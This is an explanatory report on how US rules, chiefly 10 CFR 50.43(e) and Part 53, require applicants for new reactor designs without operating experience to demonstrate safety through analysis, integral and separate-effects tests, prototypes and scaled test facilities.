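# Testing requirements for new reactor designs without operating experience

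## What a reactor must be shown to do, and why operating experience matters

Before a company may run a new type of nuclear power reactor, it has to give a regulator evidence that the reactor's safety features will work. For a familiar design, much of that evidence is operating experience, the record of how reactors of the same type have behaved in service. A new design has no such record, so the company relies on calculations, laboratory experiments, fuel tests, data from old research reactors and, sometimes, a first plant started up gradually. In the United States, the company applying for a licence or design approval (the applicant) must demonstrate safety, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the demonstration. Every commercial US plant now running is a light-water reactor, cooled and moderated by ordinary water, and most US operating experience comes from this type.

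### Decay heat and the three safety functions

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, mostly of uranium-235. Each split, or fission, releases two or three neutrons, some of which split more atoms. When each fission causes exactly one more on average, the chain reaction continues at a steady rate, which is called criticality. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators lower the power by pushing rods into the core and raise it by pulling them out. In an emergency, the protection system inserts all the rods at once, which cuts the power sharply within seconds. The insertion takes two to four seconds, according to the NRC training manual *The Fission Process and Heat Production*.

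A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992) gives the usual figures: roughly 7% of the earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2% after an hour and 1% after a day, with a much slower decline after that. A day after shutdown, a large plant that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would still be producing about 30 megawatts, enough to boil away more than a thousand tonnes of water a day. If nothing removes this heat, the core gets hotter until the fuel melts. In a light-water reactor, the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, normally run at about 340°C. According to the NRC manual, cladding damage may begin at about 980°C, and significant fuel damage is expected at sustained temperatures above about 1,200°C.

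The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out three fundamental safety functions for any nuclear plant in its design requirements and repeats them in *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants*. In all plant states, including accidents, the plant must control the chain reaction, remove heat from the fuel and confine radioactive material. In a light-water reactor, the successive barriers that confine this material are the ceramic fuel pellet, its cladding, the steel boundary of the cooling system and the containment building. Confinement depends on heat removal because decay heat can overheat the core and destroy these barriers.

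### Four types of reactor

Light-water reactors keep their water under high pressure so that it stays liquid, or boils in a controlled way, at around 300°C. The loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break lets the water escape as steam, has shaped their regulation. The water also slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission, so losing it tends to stop the chain reaction, but the decay heat remains. Recent light-water designs differ from older ones mostly in their emergency cooling, which relies on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps.

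High-temperature gas-cooled reactors use helium as coolant and graphite to slow neutrons. Their usual fuel is TRISO, which consists of uranium kernels under a millimetre wide, each sealed in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. The fuel withstands far higher temperatures than metal-clad rods, and the mass of graphite warms slowly, so some designs can shed decay heat through the vessel wall with no coolant flowing. Much of the safety case therefore relies on the particle coatings, rather than the building, to contain radioactive material. The applicant also has to consider air or water leaking in and attacking the graphite.

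A sodium-cooled fast reactor uses liquid sodium to carry heat and has no moderator to slow the neutrons. Sodium boils at about 880°C at atmospheric pressure, so the coolant needs no thick pressure vessel and does not flash into vapor if it leaks. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. In some cores, boiling sodium also speeds up the chain reaction, whereas boiling water in a light-water reactor slows it down.

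Molten-salt reactors use a hot liquid salt, again at low pressure. In many versions, the uranium is dissolved in the salt. These versions have no fuel rods to melt, and the operator can drain the fuel into tanks shaped so that the chain reaction cannot continue. They also lack the fuel pellets and cladding that serve as the first barriers in the light-water design. Radioactive material and its decay heat travel with the salt through pumps and heat exchangers, and the salt can corrode the metal that contains it.

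All four types can use the NRC's newest licensing framework, an optional rule open to any reactor technology, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. The three functions are the same for all four types, but the physical processes that perform each function differ, and so do the measurements an applicant needs.

### Passive safety features and weak driving forces

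Many of the new designs rely on passive safety features, which work by gravity, natural circulation or stored energy, without pumps or outside power. A passive system may still use active parts "in a very limited way" to get started, according to the definition Aksan (2011) taught in an IAEA course. In practice, that usually means a valve that has to open.

A typical system cools the core through a heat exchanger sitting in a pool of water some metres above it. Hot fluid rises from the core, gives up its heat in the pool, becomes denser and sinks back. The pressure that drives this flow is approximately

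Δp = Δρ × g × H,

where Δρ is the difference in density between the cold and hot columns of fluid, g is the acceleration of gravity and H is the height between core and heat exchanger. With a density difference of 100 kilograms per cubic metre and a height of 10 metres, Δp comes to about 10 kilopascals, a tenth of atmospheric pressure. A main coolant pump in a large plant supplies several hundred.

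A small driving pressure leaves little margin to overcome resistance to flow. The NRC's staff raised this concern about the design of Westinghouse's AP600, a light-water reactor with passive emergency cooling. Taylor (1992), in *Integral System Testing Requirements for Westinghouse's AP600 Plant*, told the agency's commissioners that many of the passive systems relied on small differences in temperature, pressure or elevation, and that fairly minor variations in these could affect performance. The safety systems could not force fluid past an obstruction such as a sticking valve, and they had no proven performance history.

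Some passive systems are predictable even though the forces driving them are weak. In a simple loop full of liquid, friction grows roughly with the square of the flow, while the density difference is proportional to the heat input divided by the flow. Balancing the two gives a flow that varies as the cube root of the heat. If the heat falls to an eighth, the flow only halves, so the loop partly regulates itself. Prediction becomes harder when steam bubbles form, when gases that will not condense blanket the heat exchanger, or when water in pools settles into hot and cold layers. It becomes harder still when the loop is part of a plant. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) reviewed the evidence for water-cooled reactors in its *Status Report on Reliability of Thermal-Hydraulic Passive Systems* (2024). Calculations of passive systems on their own, including some tested at full scale, had small errors.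 The expected errors became large once the same system interacted with the rest of a reactor, where feedback between systems can produce instabilities that neither has alone.

An active system usually fails because something breaks, such as when a pump seizes or a diesel generator does not start. A passive system can fail with every part intact if an unlucky combination of temperatures, pressures and flow resistances leaves it removing too little heat. Its reliability is therefore harder to demonstrate than its simple hardware suggests. Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis*, a paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, report that including the uncertainties in models and starting conditions can change a reliability estimate by orders of magnitude. Regulators have therefore tended to look for ample safety margins and give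 less weight to the calculated failure probability. Passive systems still have the advantage that they do not depend on outside power or quick action by operators, and NEA concluded that designers had managed the difficulties in practice.

### The kinds of evidence an applicant can offer

US rules let an applicant rely on a combination of analysis, tests and experience. Analysis means running a safety-analysis code, a computer program that predicts how the plant behaves in a transient or accident. In the method NEA sets out for a passive system that has not yet been built, the analyst lists the accidents in which the system must work, identifies the physical processes and the parameters that govern them, and defines what counts as failure. The analyst then chooses a suitable code, estimates the uncertainty in each input, and runs the calculation many times to see how often the system falls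 short. A code can cover thousands of accidents that no one would stage, but someone has to think of the relevant processes first, and NEA found no accepted guideline for identifying everything that might make a passive system fail. The code must also be validated by comparing its predictions with measurements, to establish where and how far it can be trusted.

Those measurements come largely from two sorts of experiment. A separate-effects test examines one component or physical process under controlled conditions, such as how a tank drains or how a valve passes steam. This makes the result easier to interpret, but in a real accident the conditions at the valve keep changing, partly in response to the valve itself. An integral test includes such interactions by using a scaled model of the whole cooling system, commonly with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Taylor wanted integral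 tests of the AP600 because the draining of one set of tanks triggered the valves that lowered the pressure, and the pressure in turn affected the draining. The drawback of an integral test is scaling distortion, a difference between model and plant behaviour caused by the model's size, pressure or materials.

A prototype plant avoids most of that distortion. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the NRC's main body of reactor rules, defines a prototype as a reactor that is used to test design features and is similar to the standard design "in all features and size". It may have extra safety equipment to protect staff and the public during testing. A prototype is the most realistic test and by far the most expensive, but nobody will deliberately cause the worst accidents, even in a prototype.

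The remaining evidence is operating experience, which comes from real, full-size plants with real operators and maintenance. Even a large amount of it may not be enough to show that a reactor does what it must.

### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose that a type of reactor suffers severe accidents at a constant average rate of λ per reactor-year, one reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year, and that accidents occur independently. The probability of seeing none in n reactor-years is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability at 5%:

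e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a design has run for n reactor-years without a severe accident, the 95% upper bound on its severe accident rate is 3/n per reactor-year, because any higher rate would have produced at least one accident with more than 95% probability. After 300 reactor-years without a severe accident, such as ten plants running for thirty years each, the bound is one accident in 100 reactor-years. Designers of new plants commonly claim rates of one in 100,000 reactor-years or lower. Supporting that figure from experience alone would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a severe accident.

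The IAEA's reactor database showed 20,551 reactor-years of operation worldwide in January 2026, for all designs since the 1950s. The requirement is nearly fifteen times larger. The 415 reactors in operation would need about 670 more years to make up the difference.

The existing record also includes the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years is a rate of one per 6,900 reactor-years or so, and the 95% upper bound on the rate for three events, 7.75/n, is about one per 2,700. These estimates are rough because they pool very different designs and because operators changed their plants after each accident. They also assume that accidents are independent, but at Fukushima the fuel melted in three reactors after one tsunami. In any case, an applicant with a new design could not simply count the 20,551 reactor-years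 as experience with its own reactor.

The calculation shows the limits of what a clean record can prove, not whether a design is dangerous. A reactor type with a true rate of one severe accident in 1,000 reactor-years, a hundred times worse than the claim, would still have a 74% chance of completing its first 300 reactor-years without one. Such a record would therefore barely distinguish it from a design that meets the claim.

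### What a fleet record does supply

Operating experience becomes far more useful when the analyst breaks a rare accident into more common events. If a certain pipe leak happens once in 100 reactor-years, and the system meant to handle it fails once in 1,000 demands, the accident happens about once in 100,000 reactor-years. About 300 reactor-years without a leak would support the first number, and 3,000 successful demands would support the second. A fleet can supply both. One hundred plants that each test twenty valves of the same kind every three months produce 8,000 demands a year. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the events are independent. This assumption usually fails because of common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several redundant channels at once. Counting failures also works much better for pumps and valves than for natural circulation, which has no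 component failures to count.

Operating a fleet also reveals problems that nobody thought to analyse. Before the Three Mile Island accident, analysts concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipes. The accident led them to focus on small leaks, in which natural circulation largely determines whether the core stays cool. Babcock & Wilcox made the plant's reactor, and Taylor points out that a full understanding of how the company's reactors behaved as whole systems came only from experiments done after the accident in MIST, a full-height, full-pressure test facility. The reactors had by then been in commercial service for years.

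Finally, plants in service provide data for validating codes. Every unplanned shutdown, pump failure or loss of outside power leaves a record of pressures, temperatures and flows at full scale, without the distortions of a scale model. Most such events are mild, so they test a code near normal operation but provide little evidence of how well it predicts the extreme conditions of an accident. An applicant with a new light-water design can still use the known properties of water and steam, failure rates for familiar valves, and codes that analysts have compared with decades of plant behaviour. An applicant with a molten-salt design has far less to draw on, because no commercial fleet has ever run its pumps and valves in hot radioactive salt.

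## The legal duty to demonstrate new safety features

US law requires the applicant to make up for a new reactor design's lack of operating experience. The central provision is paragraph (e) of section 50.43 in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.43(e)). It allows the NRC to approve a new kind of power reactor only if the applicant has demonstrated its safety features through analysis, tests or experience, or has tested a full-size prototype. The text is in *§ 50.43 Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

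### Which designs the rule covers

The rule applies to any design that differs significantly from the light-water designs that the NRC licensed before 1997, as every gas-cooled, sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactor does. It also applies to any design, whatever its coolant, that uses "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to perform its safety functions. This includes light-water reactors with passive emergency cooling, such as the AP600.

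The cut-off year is fixed, so the rule still applies to a design as it ages. Westinghouse's AP1000, the larger successor to the AP600, has run commercially in China since 2018 and still counts as new under the rule. But an applicant can now cite that operating experience as evidence.

The rule applies to five kinds of application for commercial power reactors. Two of them, design certification and standard design approval, cover a standard design with no particular site. The NRC issues a certification as a regulation, while its staff issue an approval. A manufacturing licence lets a company build reactors in a factory. An operating licence lets the owner run a finished plant, and a combined licence covers construction and operation together.

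The testing clause originally applied only to applicants for design certification. The NRC wrote it in 1989 as part of Part 52, then a new set of rules that let a company have a design certified before anyone chose a site. A company that took the same reactor through the older Part 50 process faced no equivalent clause. The NRC removed this difference when it rewrote Part 52, moving the clause to Part 50 in August 2007 and extending it to more types of application. The NRC's *Voting Summary* (2007) records that all five commissioners approved the rewrite.

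### Two ways to satisfy the rule

The first route has three conditions, and the applicant must meet all of them.

The applicant must first demonstrate the performance of each safety feature. This condition applies to each feature separately, so strong evidence about emergency cooling cannot compensate for weak evidence about the shutdown system. The applicant may use analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination, so it could satisfy this condition by calculation alone.

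The applicant must also show that the interdependent effects among the safety features, such as those between the AP600's draining tanks and pressure-lowering valves, are acceptable. It can again use a mix of analysis, tests and experience.

The third condition requires enough data on the safety features to assess the analytical tools, which in practice means validating the safety-analysis codes, so that an applicant cannot rely on unchecked calculation. The data must cover a sufficient range of normal operation, transients and specified accident sequences, "including equilibrium core conditions". A reactor starts with fresh fuel, and after several refuellings the core settles into a steady mixture of fresh and partly used fuel, containing plutonium and fission products. This equilibrium core gives off more decay heat than a new one and responds differently to temperature changes. An experiment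 with electric heaters cannot reproduce those nuclear effects, so the applicant has to get the data from irradiated fuel, an older reactor or some other source.

The second route replaces all three conditions with acceptable testing of a prototype plant over the same range. A prototype must match the standard design in size, so a test reactor at a tenth of the power does not qualify, even if it is otherwise very similar to the commercial plant. Its measurements can still count under the first route as part of a test programme. Because the tests must cover an equilibrium core, a prototype may have to run for years before its owner can complete them.

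A prototype reactor has to run to produce the evidence that it is safe to run. The NRC may therefore impose extra requirements on the prototype's siting, safety features or operation during the testing period, such as a remote site, a stronger containment than the standard design has, or a limit on power until certain tests succeed. If the tests go well, later plants might not need the same restrictions.

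The developers of the AP600, AP1000 and NuScale designs all took the first route, which is cheaper and lets a company sell its first full-size plant as a commercial one.

### Why construction permits are different

The list in 50.43(e) does not include construction permits. Under Part 50, a company may apply first for a permit to build and later for a licence to operate. It can therefore start building before it has demonstrated its new safety features.

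Section 50.34(a) sets a different requirement for the first step, the construction permit. In a preliminary safety analysis, the applicant must identify any structures, systems or components whose design still needs research and development. It must also describe the research programme that will resolve the open safety questions, with a schedule showing that they will be resolved by the latest date for completing construction. To issue the permit, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the programme will succeed in time and that the company can build and run the plant at the proposed site without undue risk to the public. The applicant does not need the evidence itself until it applies for an operating licence.

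The NRC issued construction permits for two non-light-water designs in 2026. The March permit was for TerraPower's Natrium, a sodium-cooled fast reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The 9 November permit was for X-energy's Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor at a Dow chemical site in Texas. The Xe-100 permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly six decades, according to *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026). Neither permit allows operation. Both designs fall under 50.43(e), so the owners will have to satisfy it when they apply for operating licences.

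The case for this arrangement is that a building site with no fuel cannot cause a nuclear accident. Research can proceed alongside construction, and the company bears the financial risk if the results are bad. The case against it is that once a company has spent billions on a finished plant, a negative finding becomes very expensive, and there will be pressure to accept thin evidence or a partial fix.

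In 1961, the US Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over a permit for the Fermi 1 fast reactor near Detroit. The majority held that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, could leave the definitive safety finding until the operating licence. In dissent, Justice Douglas warned that by then the money already invested would bias the decision towards the applicant and against the public.

A faster schedule adds to this worry. TerraPower applied in March 2024, and the NRC planned to complete its review in August 2026, but the staff issued their safety evaluation nine months early. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* attributed this to political pressure from Congress and the White House. Finishing early does not show that the staff missed anything, but any questions they don't settle before construction have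 to be settled afterwards, when changes cost more.

### The same duty in Part 53

Part 53, the NRC's new optional framework, came into force on 29 April 2026. Its counterpart to 50.43(e) is the opening paragraph of eCFR's *§ 53.440 Design requirements*, which requires the applicant to demonstrate that each design feature needed to handle accidents and other abnormal events meets the criteria set for its function. The applicant may use analysis, test programmes, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination, and must consider interdependent effects across the whole plant.

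The NRC considers the two provisions to be based on the same basic requirement, but they differ in several ways. Section 53.440 has no 1997 cut-off and applies to every design under Part 53. It treats prototype testing as one kind of evidence among several instead of a separate way to comply. The demonstration must also cover the range of conditions over the plant's lifetime, and other paragraphs require the applicant to qualify materials for their service conditions and evaluate ageing, chemical attack and radiation damage. These requirements matter for a molten-salt reactor, where slow corrosion might cause a component to fail even if it passed every test when new.

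The Part 53 paragraph also has no equivalent of the clause in 50.43(e) that requires sufficient data to assess analytical tools. Part 53 covers those tools separately, so applicants still have to qualify them, but 50.43(e) links calculation to measurement more explicitly.

### Citing a reactor that another agency authorised

Some companies may have run a reactor before they apply to the NRC. The Department of Energy (DOE) can authorise certain test and demonstration reactors itself, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can authorise reactors for military use. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule on how applicants for commercial licences may use results from these reactors. The rule adds paragraph (f) to section 50.43 and a matching provision to section 53.440. The NRC expected to publish the rule the following week, and it would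 take effect 30 days later, in late November.

The rule grew out of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Section 5(d) called for an expedited pathway for designs that DOE or the military had tested and that had "demonstrated the ability to function safely". The NRC was to consider only risks from the new commercial use and not revisit risks that DOE or the military had already addressed.

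The final rule requires the applicant to identify how aspects of the earlier authorisation satisfy the NRC's own regulations, including 50.43(e). The applicant must also address any changes to the design, its functions, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind its safety case. For example, the maker of a small reactor that has run in the Idaho desert might want to sell a version with three times the power on the Gulf Coast. The larger core would have three times the decay heat to remove, and the new site would have hurricanes and more people nearby. The Idaho results might help validate a code, but they would not settle the questions raised by the larger core and the new site.

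In its April draft, the NRC (2026) proposed a subparagraph, (e)(3), joined to the two existing routes by "or". Read literally, this would have let an applicant satisfy the rule by including "consideration of relevant information" from an authorised and tested design, without meeting the conditions of either existing route. The final rule instead puts the provision in a separate paragraph that refers back to (e). A prior authorisation is now a way to show that the design meets the existing requirement, not an exemption from it.

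The NRC received 136 comment submissions on the proposal. In response, it clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every applicable requirement and added examples of the information they might use, according to its press release, which Newsroom America reposted as *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

Supporters of the rule see little sense in making engineers repeat a sound analysis because a different agency reviewed it first. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Public Comment on NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized* (2026) argued that the rule could reduce duplication and speed up deployment, but asked the NRC to state that an earlier authorisation may inform its safety finding and never replace it. The comment also noted that DOE's pilot projects might not address matters such as decommissioning or a plant's full life cycle, and asked how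 the rule would apply to construction permits as opposed to operating licences.

In *Comments by Beyond Nuclear, Inc., Nuclear Information and Resource Service* (2026), two groups opposed to nuclear power and eleven allies objected to the proposal largely on legal grounds. They argued that it replaced the Atomic Energy Act's standard, "adequate protection" of public health and safety, with an undefined notion of functioning "safely", and that it let the NRC accept another agency's findings without checking them. Their most far-reaching argument was that the reactors in DOE's pilot programme needed NRC licences in the first place, because a 1974 statute gives the NRC licensing power over demonstration reactors operated to show their suitability for commercial use, and DOE describes the programme as a way to fast-track commercial licensing.

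The same 1974 law split the old Atomic Energy Commission so that one body would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC’s “Nuclear Rubberstamp Commission” Rule* (2026) called the proposal a return to the earlier arrangement. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected the charge of rubber-stamping and told reporters that the agency would "make and own its decisions", as quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026).

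The final wording answers the objection that a prior authorisation could replace the requirements of 50.43(e), but it does not settle how closely NRC staff will check what another agency has accepted. In April the NRC expected that it would not need to repeat technical reviews of the same scope. It could make the final decision itself, as Nieh promised, but base it on calculations its staff had not redone.

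How much this matters depends on the quality of the first review. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2026) cited a National Public Radio report that DOE had quietly rewritten the safety directives behind its reactor authorisations. According to Lyman, DOE had cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much to the companies' discretion. However, Nuclear News reported that twelve NRC staff were working with DOE on its pilot projects. These staff may know a design's weak points before its maker applies for a commercial licence.

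An authorisation records that officials judged a reactor acceptable to run, whereas 50.43(e) requires data. A reactor that has only reached zero-power criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction at almost no heat output, has produced useful nuclear measurements but almost no data on the removal of decay heat.

The NRC's guidance for this pathway, DANU-ISG-2026-02, took effect on 23 November 2026. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) reports that the guidance is voluntary and maps the agency's requirements in only some areas of safety. Developers are meant to consult it while preparing their case for DOE or the military, so that the evidence they produce also serves the NRC's review.

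The Nuclear Innovation Alliance complained in its *Public Comment on Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) that the draft repeatedly told staff to use earlier work "to the maximum extent practical" without explaining how. In places, the draft seemed to call for staff to rely heavily on the earlier analysis and also assess the same issue afresh. The group also suggested a remedy for one common gap, where DOE had analysed a reactor only for a site with mild earthquakes. The applicant could either redo the analysis for harsher conditions or accept a licence condition confining the reactor to similar sites.

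Further changes to the rules are pending. Proposed Part 57, for microreactors and others with comparable risks, has a similar provision on prior authorisations. Comments on it closed on 15 June 2026 (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, 2026), and the NRC still described it as a proposal in October. The NRC also proposed a much broader, 553-page licensing overhaul at the start of July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). On 22 October, the NRC called the rule on prior authorisations its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order, so the overhaul was not yet final either.

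### Who decides what is sufficient

Neither "sufficient data" nor "reasonable assurance" has a numerical definition. Before the NRC issues an operating licence, it must find reasonable assurance that the owner can run the plant without endangering public health and safety. In a 2009 decision on renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commissioners declined to equate "reasonable assurance" with 95% confidence or any other percentage. They said it depends on sound technical judgement and compliance with the regulations.

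The regulation is vague for a good reason. A gas-cooled reactor that relies on its fuel coatings needs irradiation tests, while a light-water reactor with passive cooling needs integral tests, and no fixed number of experiments would suit both. But the vagueness also means that an applicant cannot be sure in advance how much evidence will be enough, and that reviewers under pressure could begin to accept less without any change to the regulation's wording.

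The judgement begins with the NRC's technical staff, who review the application and write a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel established by Congress, then gives its opinion on important cases. The commission makes the final decision, which can be challenged in court. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule focusing the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). First-of-a-kind designs remain within the committee's scope. It may be harder to decide whether a change in a later version of a design is novel enough for the committee to review.

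When an applicant's evidence is insufficient, NRC staff usually first ask for more information. They may press for further tests, as they did with the AP600. The applicant can also reduce what it has to prove, for instance by lowering the reactor's power or adding a conventional backup to a passive system. The NRC can attach conditions to a licence or refuse one. In January 2022 it denied Oklo's application to build and operate a small fast reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information on potential accidents and the classification of safety equipment. Oklo remained free to apply again.

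The review deadline limits which of these remedies an applicant can use. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that Trump's orders directed the NRC to finish approvals for new designs within 18 months. A fuel irradiation or a large integral test programme can take several years. If reviewers find a serious gap halfway through the review, the missing experiment will probably not be finished by the deadline, so an applicant has a strong incentive to agree with the NRC, before applying, on what it must test.

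## Choosing what to test and scaling it down

An applicant that wants to agree on its tests with the NRC in advance needs a defensible way to choose them. A small leak in a light-water reactor can involve more than a hundred physical processes, and no experiment reproduces them all accurately. Engineers have to decide which processes matter most, and then how small a scale model can be while still reproducing them.

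### Ranking the phenomena

The usual tool for choosing what to test is a phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT. The NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* describes it as a systematic way of gathering information from experts and ranking its importance for a decision. A panel of experts picks an accident, divides it into phases and agrees on a figure of merit, a quantity that determines whether the plant stays safe, such as the water level above the core. The experts list the phenomena at work in each component during each phase, then rate each phenomenon for its effect on the figure of merit and for how well engineers understand it.

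The two ratings together determine what work is needed. The applicant can usually rely on existing data for an important phenomenon that engineers understand well, and a pessimistic assumption will often do for an unimportant one that they understand badly. The test money goes to phenomena that are important but poorly understood. Even then, engineers first search earlier programmes for suitable data and build new experiments only where the data fall short (Bhowmik, Sabharwall and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling methodologies and similarity analysis for thermal hydraulics test facility development*).

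A PIRT can also help justify running fewer tests. For the AP1000, Westinghouse's experts and outside specialists drew up four tables and compared them with those for the smaller AP600. Westinghouse's *Conclusions and Application of Scaling Studies* (2001) reported that the two sets of tables were very similar. The most significant difference was entrainment, in which fast-moving steam carries water out of the reactor through the valves that lower its pressure. Entrainment could matter more in the AP1000 because its core produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, compared with 1,933 for the AP600. Westinghouse concluded that the AP600 tests were sufficient for the larger plant.

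The choice of panel members matters because a designer's engineers know the plant best but also have an interest in a short list. The NRC ran its own exercise with DOE on five topics to find out what research was needed to license a planned US high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (Idaho National Laboratory's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Panel Meeting Summary Report*). Mancey, Cluff and colleagues ran a similar exercise at Canadian Nuclear Laboratories for a severe accident in a generic molten-salt reactor.

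The method's main weakness is that experts cannot rank a phenomenon they have not thought of. They can also misjudge the importance of a phenomenon they do consider. In Oregon State University's APEX facility, a scale model of the AP600, a surge line connected the cooling loop to the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The designers sized this line to reproduce changes in the pattern of steam and water flow. After the AP600 tests, the analysts Bessette and Di Marzo concluded that the rate at which the pressurizer drained mattered more, and the university fitted a narrower line before testing the AP1000.

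A missing phenomenon is harder to correct. Engineers design the model to reproduce the phenomena on the list, so it may suppress one that nobody listed, and the tests will then appear to confirm that the list was complete. Panels can reduce this risk by including people from outside the project and revising the list after each round of tests. Experiments under conditions well beyond those of the expected accidents also help, because they may reveal unexpected behaviour.

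### Dimensionless groups and the two-tiered method

Full-scale nuclear tests of a whole reactor system are neither feasible nor safe, according to Bhowmik and colleagues, so designers rely on scale models. Shrinking every part by the same factor does not work, because gravity stays the same. If a model is a quarter as tall as the plant, its columns of water exert a quarter of the pressure.

Engineers use dimensionless groups to design scaled-down tests. Each group is a ratio between two competing effects, such as buoyancy and friction, in which the units cancel. If every relevant group has the same value in the model and the plant, the same equations describe both, and engineers can convert measurements from one to the other with fixed factors.

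A reactor accident involves too many dimensionless groups for a test to match them all, so the analyst has to determine which ones matter. Zuber set out a method for this, hierarchical two-tiered scaling (H2TS), for the NRC in 1991. *Scaling analysis for the OSU AP600 test facility (APEX)* (Reyes and Hochreiter, 1998) describes the APEX work as the method's first application. The analyst divides the plant into systems, components, materials and phases such as steam and liquid, and identifies the level at which each process acts. A top-down analysis then applies conservation of mass, momentum and energy to the whole system, and a bottom-up analysis examines the important local processes in detail.

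For each process, the top-down analysis gives a characteristic time ratio,

Π = ω × τ,

where ω is the rate at which the process transfers mass, momentum or energy, as a fraction per second, and τ is the time the fluid spends in the region. Suppose that water takes 100 seconds to pass through a vessel, and that the walls add 0.05% to its energy each second. Then Π is 0.05, and the analyst can probably neglect the walls. A process with Π above 1 has time to change the outcome. These numbers provide a check on the panel's opinions, although the equations contain only the processes that someone wrote into them.

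The same ratio measures how badly a model misrepresents a process. The distortion factor, 1 − Π(model)/Π(plant), is zero for a perfect match, and a value of 0.05 means the model transfers 5% too little.

### A natural-circulation loop

Take a closed loop of water with a heater at the bottom and a cooler at height H above it. Water of density ρ and specific heat c flows at velocity u through pipes of area A. The heater supplies heat at a rate Q, and the hot side is ΔT warmer than the cold side. Water expands by a fraction β per degree, and K is a resistance coefficient that combines pipe friction with the effect of bends and valves. In steady flow, buoyancy balances friction, and the flow carries away all the heat:

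ρβΔT × gH = K × ρu²/2

Q = ρcAu × ΔT

Dividing the first equation by ρu² gives βΔTgH/u² = K/2. The left side is the Richardson number, a dimensionless ratio of buoyancy to the inertia of the flow.

Now suppose that the model uses water at the plant's temperatures, so that ρ, c, β and ΔT are the same in both. Let the subscript R mean the model's value divided by the plant's. The balances reduce to u_R² × K_R = H_R and Q_R = A_R × u_R. The time water takes to travel round the loop is proportional to H/u. Therefore:

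- velocity: u_R = √(H_R/K_R)
- time: t_R = √(H_R × K_R)
- power: Q_R = A_R × √(H_R/K_R)

APEX has a quarter of the plant's height, 1/48 of its flow area and the same resistance coefficient. The formulas therefore give half the velocity, half the time and 1/96 of the power, so an hour of the accident takes 30 minutes in the model. The scaling analysis in the NRC's *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification* confirms the velocity, time and resistance ratios. Westinghouse treats the power ratio as proprietary, but the analysis also states that the model needs 1.06 megawatts to represent 3% of the AP1000's 3,400 megawatts, which is 102 megawatts, or about 96 times as much. The volume ratio should be 1/4 × 1/48, or 1/192, which matches the figure in *Results from the NRC AP600 testing program*.

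NuScale, which designed a small light-water reactor cooled by natural circulation even in normal operation, made a different choice for its loop at the same university. *Overview of NuScale Testing Programs*, by Houser, Young and Rasmussen, gives a length ratio of 1:3, a volume ratio of 1:253 and a time ratio of 1:1. The flow area is then 3/253 of the plant's, or about 1/84. For events to unfold in real time, H_R × K_R must equal 1, so the loop needs three times the plant's resistance coefficient. Designers can add resistance with an orifice, a plate with a hole in it. The loop's velocity is a third of the plant's, and its power is 1/253 of the plant's.

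| Model ÷ plant | APEX | NuScale loop | Full-height loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Flow area | 1/48 | 1/84 | 1/48 |
| Resistance coefficient | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Velocity | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Time | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Power | 1/96 | 1/253 | 1/48 |

The full-height column is an example of power-to-volume scaling, which keeps the plant's height and timing and reduces only the flow area. Most of the older integral facilities used it, according to *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling* (Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues, 2016). In practice, designers often start with the space available. In the method described in a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, they choose the length ratio to fit that space and the area ratio to fit pipe they can buy, and these two ratios determine the velocity and power ratios.

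### Why every model distorts something

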